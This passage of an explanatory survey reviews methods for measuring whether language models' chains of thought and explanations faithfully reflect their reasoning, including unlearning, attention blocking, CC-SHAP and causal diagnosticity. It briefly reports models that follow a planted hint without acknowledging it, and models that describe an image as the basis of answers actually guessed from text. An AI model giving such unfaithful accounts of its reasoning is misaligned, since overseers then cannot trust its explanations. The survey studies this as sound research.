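| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The type of error doesn't explain the trend. Gemma followed 3.9% of numerical errors on GSM8K but 64.5% of those on the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard.

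The split between ignoring and correcting an error is much less certain. The share of the other cases that counted as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the judge's instructions. The distinction matters because a test that checks only the final answer treats a correction as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning, even though a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has used that reasoning.

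If a model ignores a corrupted step, it can do without that step, but the original step may still have described the model's method. Jia and Mu therefore go too far in concluding that on easy tasks "the trace carries no signal". If a model follows an error, that doesn't show its original reasoning was complete, because an argument for "Hohokam" can influence the answer without mentioning the professor.

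Editing the written reasoning tests what Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness. A post-hoc explanation cannot have this property because it comes after the answer and cannot have influenced it. A tester could edit a bank model's explanation of a refusal, give it back to the model and ask again, but that would test a new decision.

### Erasing a step from the model itself

Deleting "1 × 2 × 3 = 6" from the text leaves the model's knowledge of multiplication intact. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the knowledge from the model's parameters:

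1. The model writes a chain of thought, which a program splits into sentences.
2. For each sentence, the researchers train a separate copy of the model to make the sentence's content words less likely.
3. Each copy answers the original question without writing any reasoning.
4. If any copy changes its answer, the chain of thought counts as faithful.

They applied this to four models with up to 8 billion parameters and four multiple-choice datasets. Training reduced the probability of the targeted sentences by 19–72% on average, while accuracy on MMLU barely changed. The trained copies gave the same answers as the original models to 95–99% of other questions from the same dataset.

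Between 22% and 71% of the chains of thought passed, depending on the model and dataset. The pass rate was higher than on the mistake test in 12 of the 16 combinations. For Llama-3-8B on ARC Challenge, a set of harder science questions, it was 40%, compared with 16% on the mistake test.

Tutek and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, because the training may fail to erase the relevant knowledge or the model may have another way to reach the answer. For example, a model that can work out 3! by multiplying and also remembers the result could lose one of these abilities and still answer 6.

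But some chains may pass by accident. Each had about five steps, and one changed answer was enough. If training on an unrelated sentence changes 4% of answers and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one accidental change is

$$1 - 0.96^5 \approx 18\%.$$

A sentence may also pass the test because it states the conclusion. Training a model not to write "so 3! is 6" could easily stop it from answering 6, however it originally reached that answer. Tutek and colleagues found that answers changed more often where the training had reduced the sentences' probability more (a correlation of 0.935), and took this as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. But the correlation may also arise because stronger training disrupts the model more.

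The method applies only to questions where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, a restriction that Zaman and Srivastava also note. It therefore excludes questions where reasoning changed the answer, and the written steps are most likely to matter in those cases.

### Tracing information from the prompt to the answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid writing a new edit for each task. They ask whether information from the prompt $P$ reaches the answer $A$ through the chain of thought $C$ or bypasses it. In their framework, faithful reasoning has three properties:

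- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer. The measure is the entropy $H_q(A \mid C)$, which is the uncertainty of a separate model $q$ about the answer given the reasoning.
- Completeness: once the reasoning is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

To measure completeness and necessity, they block parts of the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier tokens. Blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt gives $p(A \mid C)$, and blocking its access to the reasoning gives $p(A \mid P)$. They compare each with the normal distribution:

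$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C)\big),$$

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\big).$$

DE stands for direct effect. A low KL-DE suggests that the answer doesn't bypass the reasoning, and a high KL-Nec suggests that the answer depends on the reasoning.

Another pair of measures uses gradients. If $g_t$ is how strongly the model's loss on the answer responds to a tiny change in token $t$, then

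$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in P} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

The researchers checked their measures on GPQA questions where a hint had changed a model's answer. Four language models acting as judges determined that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. On KL-Nec, it scored as significantly less faithful, contrary to the judges' verdict, because hiding the reasoning changed its answers less.

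The hint itself may explain this. Suppose a model openly follows a professor's hint and chooses B with 95% probability. With its reasoning blocked, it can still see the hint and chooses B with 90% probability. Treating all the other options as one, KL-Nec is

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.02,$$

which suggests that the reasoning hardly matters, although it honestly reports the hint. The model that ignored an error about 3! poses the same problem.

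Jia and colleagues now treat the gradient measures as their main ones, partly because KL-DE also proved unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. But comparing two models is a weak validation, since a worthless measure would rank them correctly half the time. The two gradient measures aren't independent, because they divide up the same total. The formula for Grad-Nec also doesn't correct for length, so a model might score higher just by writing more.

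Another weakness of blocking attention is that the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens already contain information from the prompt. The answer can draw on this information even if the words don't express it, as happened with DeepSeek V3's dots. The entropy measure should catch a chain of thought made of dots, but not a persuasive argument for Hohokam that doesn't mention the professor. That argument could be sufficient, complete and necessary in this framework and still leave out why the model made it.

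### Removing internal features that two answers share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, look inside the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers often interpret these features as concepts. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record which features are active at the answer.
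2. The model answers again after a chain of thought, and they record the active features in the same way.
3. They subtract the features common to both answers from the internal state behind the direct answer.
4. They measure how far the probability of that answer falls.

If $r$ is the original internal state, $r'$ the state without the shared features and $\hat{y}$ the answer, the score is

$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r').$$

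A large drop counts as evidence that the chain of thought draws on concepts that support the answer. The researchers tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters and compared the shared features with several alternatives. These are the average drops for Qwen3-8B.

| Features removed | LogiQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both answers | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Same number of random features active only in the direct answer | 0.17 | 0.10 |
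| Features active only in the direct answer, matched for overall strength | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Same number of the strongest features in the direct answer | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The shared features clearly matter more than random ones on LogiQA, but on GSM8K random features produce over half the effect. The gap is larger for Gemma-2-9B on LogiQA, where the effect is 0.36 for shared features and about 0.05 or less for random and strength-matched ones. Features for the answer letters (A to D) contributed almost nothing. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, only 30% of the effect remained when the researchers left intact the features that were shared on more than 90% of questions. Most of that effect may come from the general format of the task.

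These controls show that the shared features influence the answer, but not that the chain of thought describes that influence, because $\Delta p$ is calculated without using what the text says. Wang and colleagues found influential shared concepts that the text did not mention. Two answers to the same question might also share features regardless of the text before the second one. A tester could check this by replacing the chain of thought with dots, or with another model's reasoning that leads to the same answer. If $\Delta p$ stayed the same, it would not be measuring anything specific to the model's own explanation.

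## Comparing which input words drive the answer and the explanation

If a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's income, the income figure should also influence the model's explanation, provided the explanation gives the real reason. Some measures of faithfulness directly compare the input's influence on the answer with its influence on the explanation, without checking what the explanation states.

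Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) made an early comparison of this kind in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. They trained T5-base to produce an answer and an explanation together, and noted that a large network could learn the two tasks separately, leaving its explanations unconnected to its answers. They looked for a connection in two ways.

### Noise and masked words

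For the first test, the researchers added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model. If the noise ruins only the answer or only the explanation, the two can't be closely connected.

One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. With little or moderate noise, the model answered "have fun" and gave a sensible reason. When the variance of the noise reached 20, it no longer gave a valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". On e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, answers and explanations broke down at similar noise levels.

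This result is weak evidence of a connection, because noise that makes the question unreadable will ruin anything the model writes about it. A translation of the question would probably fail at a similar level of noise, even though it gives no reasons for the answer.

In the second, more specific test, the researchers used gradients to find the tokens that mattered most to the answer. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these tokens, retrained the model on the masked data and measured how much its explanations helped another model find the correct answer. By this measure, masking the tokens that mattered to the answer harmed the explanations more than masking random tokens did. Masking the tokens that mattered to the explanation also harmed the answers more than random masking did.

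Some words, such as "hamburger" and "friends", matter to almost any task involving the question, so a comparison with random tokens, which include words like "a" and "with", is easy to pass. The retrained model may also have learned to rely on different words than the original did. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the tests only loosely define how similar the two outputs must be.

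### Shapley values

Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, scores each explanation using Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced these in game theory in 1953 as a fair way to divide a reward among players who earned it together. In CC-SHAP, the players are the input tokens and the reward is the probability of an output token. A token's Shapley value is the change in that probability when the token is revealed, averaged over every order in which the input tokens could be revealed.

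Shapley values can detect the two overlapping rules for refusing a loan, while tests that change one fact at a time miss them. An applicant's low income and postcode are each enough for a refusal, and with neither, the model would approve the loan. If income appears first, it raises the probability of refusal from 0 to 1, and the postcode then adds nothing. If the postcode appears first, it accounts for the whole increase and income adds nothing. Averaging each fact's contribution over the two orders gives it a Shapley value of 0.5.

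For $N$ input tokens, the value of token $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $v(S)$ is the probability of the output token when the model sees only the tokens in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $j$. A token that never makes a difference gets zero, and a token that lowers the probability on average gets a negative value. The values of all the tokens add up to the difference between the probability with the full input and the probability with everything hidden.

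The number of possible groups doubles with each extra token, so an input of 50 tokens has over $10^{15}$ groups. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore estimate the values from $2N + 1$ random groups, where $N$ is the number of tokens, or 101 groups for 50 tokens.

### From Shapley values to CC-SHAP

CC-SHAP takes five steps:

1. The model answers, and the tester calculates the Shapley value of each input token for the answer.
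2. The model explains, and the tester calculates the Shapley values again for every token of the explanation.
3. For each output token $t$, the tester divides each value by the sum of their absolute sizes. This gives contribution ratios, which are comparable between tokens:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}.$$

4. The tester averages the ratios over the $T$ tokens of the explanation:

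$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_j^t.$$

5. The score is the cosine similarity between the contributions to the answer, $a$, and those to the explanation, $c$:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j c_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}}.$$

The score is 1 if the contributions are in the same proportions, 0 if the two sets are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites.

In an invented example, a loan file consists of three words, and the explanation has only two tokens.

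| | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratios for the answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Shapley values, first token of explanation | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ratios, first token | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, second token of explanation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ratios, second token | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average ratios for the explanation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The score is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{0.46}\,\sqrt{0.38}} = \frac{0.16}{0.418} \approx 0.38.$$

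Income contributed most to the refusal, while the postcode contributed most to the explanation, so the match is poor.

The third step strongly affects this result. The input influenced the second token ten times as strongly as the first, but after normalisation both count equally. Averaging the raw Shapley values instead would give a score of about 0.02. In real explanations, many tokens are words like "the", which may depend more on the sentence so far than on the question. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, argue that averaging is fair if all tokens are equally important, but acknowledge that they can't show it is better than the alternatives.

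### What the score offers and what it costs

CC-SHAP works for post-hoc explanations and chains of thought, without requiring anyone to write a counterfactual or judge whether an explanation mentions something. It gives each explanation a graded score instead of a pass or fail, and shows which input words influenced the answer and the explanation differently. To estimate the Shapley values, it runs the model on many versions of the question with random words hidden, so Parcalabescu and Frank's description of the method as free of input edits is true only of edits that someone has to design. Inputs with hidden words can be at least as unnatural as those with a random adjective added.

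The calculation takes about four minutes per example, so Parcalabescu and Frank tested only 100 questions from each of five tasks. Like CCT, it also needs the model's output probabilities, so they used 11 open models. These are the average scores for post-hoc explanations on e-SNLI, excluding the much older GPT-2.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.11 | 0.13 |
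| Llama 2 13B | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | 0.18 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than their base versions on the other tasks too, while Falcon showed no clear pattern. Model size made no consistent difference.

It is hard to tell whether 0.18 is good, because nobody knows what a faithful explanation would score. Averages ranged from −0.37 to 0.35 across all tasks and both types of explanation. GPT-2 had the highest, for chains of thought on ComVE, where it answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A weak model could get that score by responding to the same few prominent words both when answering and when explaining. Scoring an explanation that argues for a different answer would provide a useful reference point.

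CC-SHAP scores varied very little when Parcalabescu and Frank ran the test three times on ComVE with seven of the models, while the results of the other tests varied considerably. They explain that the input contributions stayed almost equal even when the model wrote a different explanation. This stability is an advantage if the explanations gave the same reason in different words, but if they gave different reasons, the score hardly responds to what an explanation states. The researchers could check this by having the model process two contradictory explanations and comparing their scores.

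### Whether a faithful explanation must use the same words

Parcalabescu and Frank think an explanation can be faithful only if the input tokens contribute similarly to it and to the answer. But a faithful explanation may draw on tokens that the answer did not. Suppose the bank's model writes, "We refused the loan because of low income. The postcode played no part." If that is true, the postcode contributed nothing to the refusal, but it probably contributed a lot to the second sentence, which mentions it. An explanation may therefore score worse the more carefully it rules out other factors.

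The sign of a contribution creates a similar problem. In the worked example, the postcode slightly lowered the probability of refusal, so its contribution to the answer is negative. An accurate explanation might be that the model refused the loan "despite the good postcode". The postcode's presence in the file makes the model more likely to write those words, so its contribution to the explanation is positive. CC-SHAP counts the difference in sign as a mismatch, although the explanation correctly describes the postcode as favourable to the applicant.

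An explanation can also be false even when its input contributions match those of the answer. If low income led to the refusal, an explanation that the income was too high could depend on the same figure to the same extent. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, use another kind of case to test whether metrics score faithful explanations higher than unfaithful ones. They alter one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. When asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. If the first copy explained its answer by citing London, the explanation would be false. It could still depend on "Paris", "capital" and "France" in much the same proportions as the true one, because the question mentions neither Berlin nor London.

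Many explanations depend on knowledge that isn't in the question. For the hamburger question, the human explanation is that eating a hamburger with friends usually "indicates a good time". Wiegreffe and colleagues use this example to show that highlighting words in the question would not adequately explain the answer. For the same reason, the model's use of "hamburger" and "friends" to produce both the answer and the explanation does not show that it relied on this common sense.

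*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) also argues that agreement over input words is not enough. It proposes a comparison based on activation patching, in which researchers replace parts of a model's internal state and measure the effect on its output. Doing this at each layer produces two maps of where in the model each part of the input matters, one for the answer and one for the explanation. The score is again based on the cosine distance between the two maps. It could reveal that the model processed the same words differently when answering and when explaining, but it still doesn't depend on whether the explanation's statement about those words is true.

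It is easier to defend the weaker premise that if an explanation calls a fact decisive, that fact should have influenced the answer. Testing this requires reading the explanation, as Matton and colleagues do in their method.

### Images and text

In their 2024 paper, Parcalabescu and Frank extended CC-SHAP to models that answer questions about images. They divided each image into patches and calculated a Shapley value for every patch and word. They then added up the absolute values to find what share of the total contribution came from text. The table shows results for post-hoc explanations from four 7-billion-parameter models on 100 questions from VQA, a set of questions about photographs.

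| Model | Text's share, answer | Text's share, explanation | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 87% | 63% | 0.22 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% | 69% | −0.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% | 84% | 0.12 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% | 83% | 0.43 |

All four models relied mostly on text for their answers and used the image more in their explanations. With a chain of thought, the image's share was usually larger still. This pattern would appear if a model guessed from the question's wording and then described the photograph as if it had based its answer on it. For example, many questions that begin "How many" have the answer "two", so a model can often be right without using the image. But the pattern could also be innocent, because an explanation usually describes more of the scene than a one-word answer does, and that takes more information from the image.

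On VALSE, where the models had to choose between a correct caption and a slightly altered one, mPLUG-Owl3 averaged 0.12 and the other three between −0.04 and −0.06. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the negative scores partly to the greater use of the image in explanations. This shift can't be the main cause for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, because text's share fell only from 91% for answers to 87% for explanations. On VQA, BakLLaVA had a much larger shift and still scored 0.22.

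The researchers also conclude that most of these models are less self-consistent than the text-only models they tested earlier. That comparison is uncertain because the two studies used different tasks. On VQA, mPLUG-Owl3 scored higher than any text-only model did on any task.

### A larger collection and a different comparison

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, built a much larger collection of over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations, with five explanations for each answer. The answers came from two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and science. At four minutes per explanation, CC-SHAP would have taken one machine over three years, so the researchers used two faster attribution methods:

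- LIME hides random sets of words, 500 times for each output, and fits a simple linear formula that estimates how much each word affects the output's probability.
- Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) moves from a blank input to the real one in 25 small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way.

Both methods measure influence on the log-probability of a whole answer or explanation:

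$$\log P(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid \mathbf{x}, y_{<t}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the input and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the output $\mathbf{y}$. This gives one set of contributions for the whole explanation, so the researchers didn't need to normalise and average over its tokens. They also excluded formatting tokens.

They compared the two sets of contributions in two ways. One was cosine similarity, as in CC-SHAP. The other was Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the words:

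$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens and $d_j$ is the difference between token $j$'s rank for the answer and its rank for the explanation. In the example of the loan file, the order for the answer is income, debt, postcode, and the order for the explanation is the reverse. The rank differences are 2, 0 and 2, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{3 \times 8} = -1.$$

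The same contributions that gave a weak positive match under cosine similarity are exact opposites under rank correlation.

Admoni and colleagues prefer rank correlation because it separates the five explanations of an answer more clearly. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on ECQA. "Worst" and "best" are the lowest and highest scores among the five explanations, averaged over questions.

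| Comparison | Attribution method | Worst | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | LIME | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Cosine similarity | LIG | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| Rank correlation | LIME | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Rank correlation | LIG | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

With cosine similarity, the best and worst explanations scored almost the same. The researchers wanted to use the scores to train models to prefer some explanations over others, and differences this small would be of little use for that. They also report that rank correlations are consistently higher than cosine similarities, and infer that models preserve how words rank by importance better than the size of each word's contribution. Their results include exceptions, such as the larger model on ARC-Easy with LIME, where the average rank correlation was 0.12 and the average cosine similarity was 0.14.

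A wider spread is useful only if it reflects differences between the explanations. In one example, the smaller model chose "windy" for a question involving sails. Its best explanation, that wind fills the sails, scored 0.25, and its worst, which emphasized calm seas, scored 0.08. But chance can produce a wide spread too. If each of five explanations ranked 50 words at random, the best and worst scores would differ by about 0.33 on average, more than the 0.27 observed with LIME. Rank correlation gives every word equal weight, including words whose contributions are too small to estimate reliably, while cosine similarity mostly reflects the few words with the largest contributions.

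Correct and incorrect answers had similar scores under both comparisons. This is expected of a faithfulness measure, since a model can accurately explain a mistake, but a score that was mostly noise would produce the same result.

The two attribution methods also rank explanations differently. On 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and LIG ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, though Admoni and colleagues call this "moderate agreement". They conclude that the methods capture different notions of importance, but random error in either method could also produce this result. Running each method twice on the same explanations would show how consistent its rankings are.

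## Whether the tests agree and can detect a false explanation

Researchers usually evaluate a new test on models and data they choose themselves, so its results are hard to compare with those of other tests. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore built the Comparative Consistency Bank, which applies seven earlier tests and CC-SHAP to the same 11 open models. It uses 100 examples from each of five tasks: e-SNLI, ComVE and three from BIG-Bench Hard.

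### Eleven models under the same tests

The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed each test on e-SNLI, for four of the models.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Test (inserted words) | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Planted hint | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Early answering | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Filler tokens | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding mistakes | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
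| Paraphrasing | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

Llama 2 7B is rated faithful 1% of the time on one test and 65% on another. Chance can't account for a gap that wide, even though the earlier tests' results vary from run to run because the models write new explanations each time. With 100 examples, a pass rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points.

Some disagreement is reasonable, since the tests measure different things. A model's answers can depend heavily on its written reasoning even if that reasoning never mentions a hint the model followed. Disagreement between tests with similar aims is more troubling. Atanasova and colleagues designed both the Counterfactual Test and the Input Reconstruction Test for post-hoc explanations, but on ComVE, Llama 2 7B chat passed the first 86% of the time and the second 19%.

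Parcalabescu and Frank attribute GPT-2's scores of 0 and 100 to its insensitivity to the edits. An answer that never changes passes the hint and paraphrasing tests and fails the other three tests that edit the reasoning. Insensitivity can't explain GPT-2's 58% on the Counterfactual Test, because if the inserted words had never changed its answer, that score would also have been 0 or 100.

The other models show a milder version of the same pattern. A model passes early answering when its answer changes after the tester cuts the reasoning short, and passes paraphrasing when its answer stays the same after the reasoning is reworded. If its answers followed the meaning of its reasoning, it would score close to 100 on both, for a total near 200. On e-SNLI, the two scores total between 89 and 105 for ten of the 11 models and 71 for the base version of Mistral. A total of 100 means that rewording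 the reasoning changes the answer as often as cutting it short. For Llama 2 7B, both changed the answer 53% of the time. The totals vary more on ComVE and on a task about ambiguous pronouns, from 77 to 131, but none comes near 200. These tests seem to have mostly measured how easily a model's answer changes, whatever the reason.

The models' poor performance on the tasks may partly explain these results. With a chain of thought, they got 32–42% of the e-SNLI questions right, where guessing would get 33%. On ComVE, where guessing would get 50%, Llama 2 13B chat was right 94% of the time without a chain of thought and 48% with one. An answer that is close to a guess can change after any edit, so these results provide little evidence about reasoning that helps a model.

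Parcalabescu and Frank also counted how often CC-SHAP correlated with each of the other tests across tasks and models. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the Counterfactual Test. The Adding Mistakes test had the second most positive correlations but also the most negative ones, so its agreement with CC-SHAP depends on the model and the task.

In the more recent *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang and colleagues compared two measures based on a model's internal features. The first is how similar the active features are when the model answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. The second, $\Delta p$, is how much removing the shared features lowers the answer's probability. Among cases with above-median similarity, 54% also had an above-median $\Delta p$, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

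### Chat models and base models

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that chat models are generally more self-consistent than their base models. All five chat models did better than their base versions on the e-SNLI hint test, and most also did better on CC-SHAP. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* supports this with a different measure, activation patching. Across models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, alignment-tuned models tended to give more faithful explanations.

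The tests that edit the reasoning give less support. On e-SNLI, early answering favoured the chat versions of Mistral and both Falcon models, but paraphrasing favoured the base versions of the same models. The chat versions changed their answers more readily, which raises the score on early answering but lowers it on paraphrasing. For Llama 2 7B, early answering favoured the base version and paraphrasing favoured the chat version. When Parcalabescu and Frank combined all the tests and tasks, the two most self-consistent models were Llama 2 13B chat and the base version of Llama 2 7B. They advise caution about this ranking because it averages very different tests.

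Chat models may also do better on some tests partly because they write longer explanations. Longer explanations accounted for many of the differences that Siegel and colleagues found between tuned and pretrained models.

### Explanations whose truth is known

Comparing tests with each other cannot show which of them is right. For that, researchers need explanations that they know to be true or false. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava create them by changing what a model believes. They call the method Causal Diagnosticity:

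1. They edit two copies of a model so that both give the same answer for different reasons. One copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both should say no.
2. They write an explanation to match each copy: "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
3. They use a faithfulness metric to score both explanations on the first copy.
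4. The metric is right if it gives the researcher explanation the higher score.

Diagnosticity is the share of pairs that the metric gets right, with half a point for a tie. For a metric $F$ and a set $Z$ of pairs, each with a faithful explanation $u_i$ and an unfaithful one $v_i$,

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{i} d_i, \qquad d_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F(u_i) > F(v_i) \\ 0.5 & \text{if } F(u_i) = F(v_i) \\ 0 & \text{if } F(u_i) < F(v_i). \end{cases}$$

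A metric that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average. Chan, Kong and Liang introduced diagnosticity in 2022 for feature attributions, using random numbers as the unfaithful explanations. Random text would not work as an explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava needed the edited copies.

They built four tasks:

- FactCheck consists of yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …". One copy can reason from capitals. The other has learned that the capital of France is Lyon, so it has to reason that Paris is a city in France.
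- Object Counting might ask how many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruits. The answer is two for both copies, but one copy has learned that the dog is a fruit and the apple an animal.
- Multi-hop Reasoning uses questions from StrategyQA that take several steps, such as whether one actor has more children than another. The copies differ in one of the facts.

The table gives the scores for Qwen2.5-7B, followed by those for Gemma-2-9B.

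| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |
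| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |

The filler tokens metric was the only one to score above 0.5 on every task with both models. Most of the other scores were close to chance.

The method can only assess metrics that can score explanations someone else supplies. This rules out the Counterfactual Test, because the model has to write a new explanation after each insertion. The metric also has to score each explanation separately, which rules out CCT and other correlations across a dataset. Several of the most widely used tests therefore have no diagnosticity score.

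### Ties and yes-or-no tests

The half point for ties matters a great deal for metrics that only give a pass or a fail. Suppose such a metric gives both explanations the same verdict in 96 of 100 pairs, prefers the true one in 3 and prefers the false one in 1. If ties count as failures, its diagnosticity is 0.03, which looks as if it nearly always prefers the false explanation. With ties split, it is

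$$\frac{3 + 0.5 \times 96}{100} = 0.51.$$

A score near zero under the stricter rule can therefore mean that a metric rarely tells two explanations apart, rather than that it usually prefers the wrong one. Counting each tie as half correct avoids this misleading score, but it makes a metric that almost always ties look like one that guesses. If a share $t$ of the pairs tie, the score must lie between $t/2$ and $1 - t/2$, which for 96 ties ($t = 0.96$) is between 0.48 and 0.52. Reporting the share of ties would distinguish the two cases.

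Zaman and Srivastava compared pass-or-fail versions of the four tests that edit the reasoning with versions that measure the change in the answer's probability. For Qwen2.5-7B on FactCheck, the filler-token test scored 0.50 as pass-or-fail and 0.83 with probabilities. Early answering and adding mistakes also scored higher with probabilities on most tasks, but paraphrasing scored slightly lower on three of the four tasks. Most published results for these tests use the pass-or-fail form.

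Simulatability scores also tie often, and the design of the experiment makes this hard to avoid. The predictor has to guess the model's answer to the same question that the explanation is about, and both explanations reveal that answer by stating that Rihanna is not a singer. A different question, such as whether Rihanna is a lawyer, would separate them. The 0.50 therefore applies to the simplest form of simulatability and not to the forms that use new questions. One of those, Chen, Zhong and colleagues' simulation precision, did fall sharply when a model had to justify an answer it had rejected.

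### Why filler tokens came first

The filler-token score is the probability of the answer after the explanation, $z$, minus its probability after meaningless dots, $z'$. Both explanations in a pair concern the same question. If the dots are the same for both and the model gives the same answer, $z'$ cancels out of the comparison:

$$F(u) - F(v) = \big(z(u) - z'\big) - \big(z(v) - z'\big) = z(u) - z(v).$$

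The metric then ranks higher whichever explanation makes the model more confident, and the dots don't affect the ranking. In the original version, the number of dots depends on the explanation's length, so their effect cancels only roughly. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing every explanation with a single group of three symbols. On FactCheck, Qwen's score rose to 0.948 whether the symbols were dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks. They attribute the improvement to the more natural input, but the cancellation would explain both the higher score and why it was the same for every symbol.

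This makes the high scores weaker evidence of how well the test works in ordinary use, where a tester has one explanation and no false one to compare it with. In one printed example, the model had to count the animals among a dog, a saxophone and a horse. It gave the right answer a probability of 0.85 after the true explanation and 0.95 after the dots. The true explanation therefore got a negative score, and a tester who saw only that score would have rejected it.

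The way the researchers edited the models may also have made the task easier. In the main experiments, they put the new fact in the prompt and told the model to use it, rather than changing the model's parameters. The prompt therefore described Rihanna as a researcher, and the false explanation contradicted it by calling her a lawyer. Losing confidence after such a contradiction is much easier than detecting that an argument for "Hohokam" leaves out the professor who prompted it.

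### Edits that did not take

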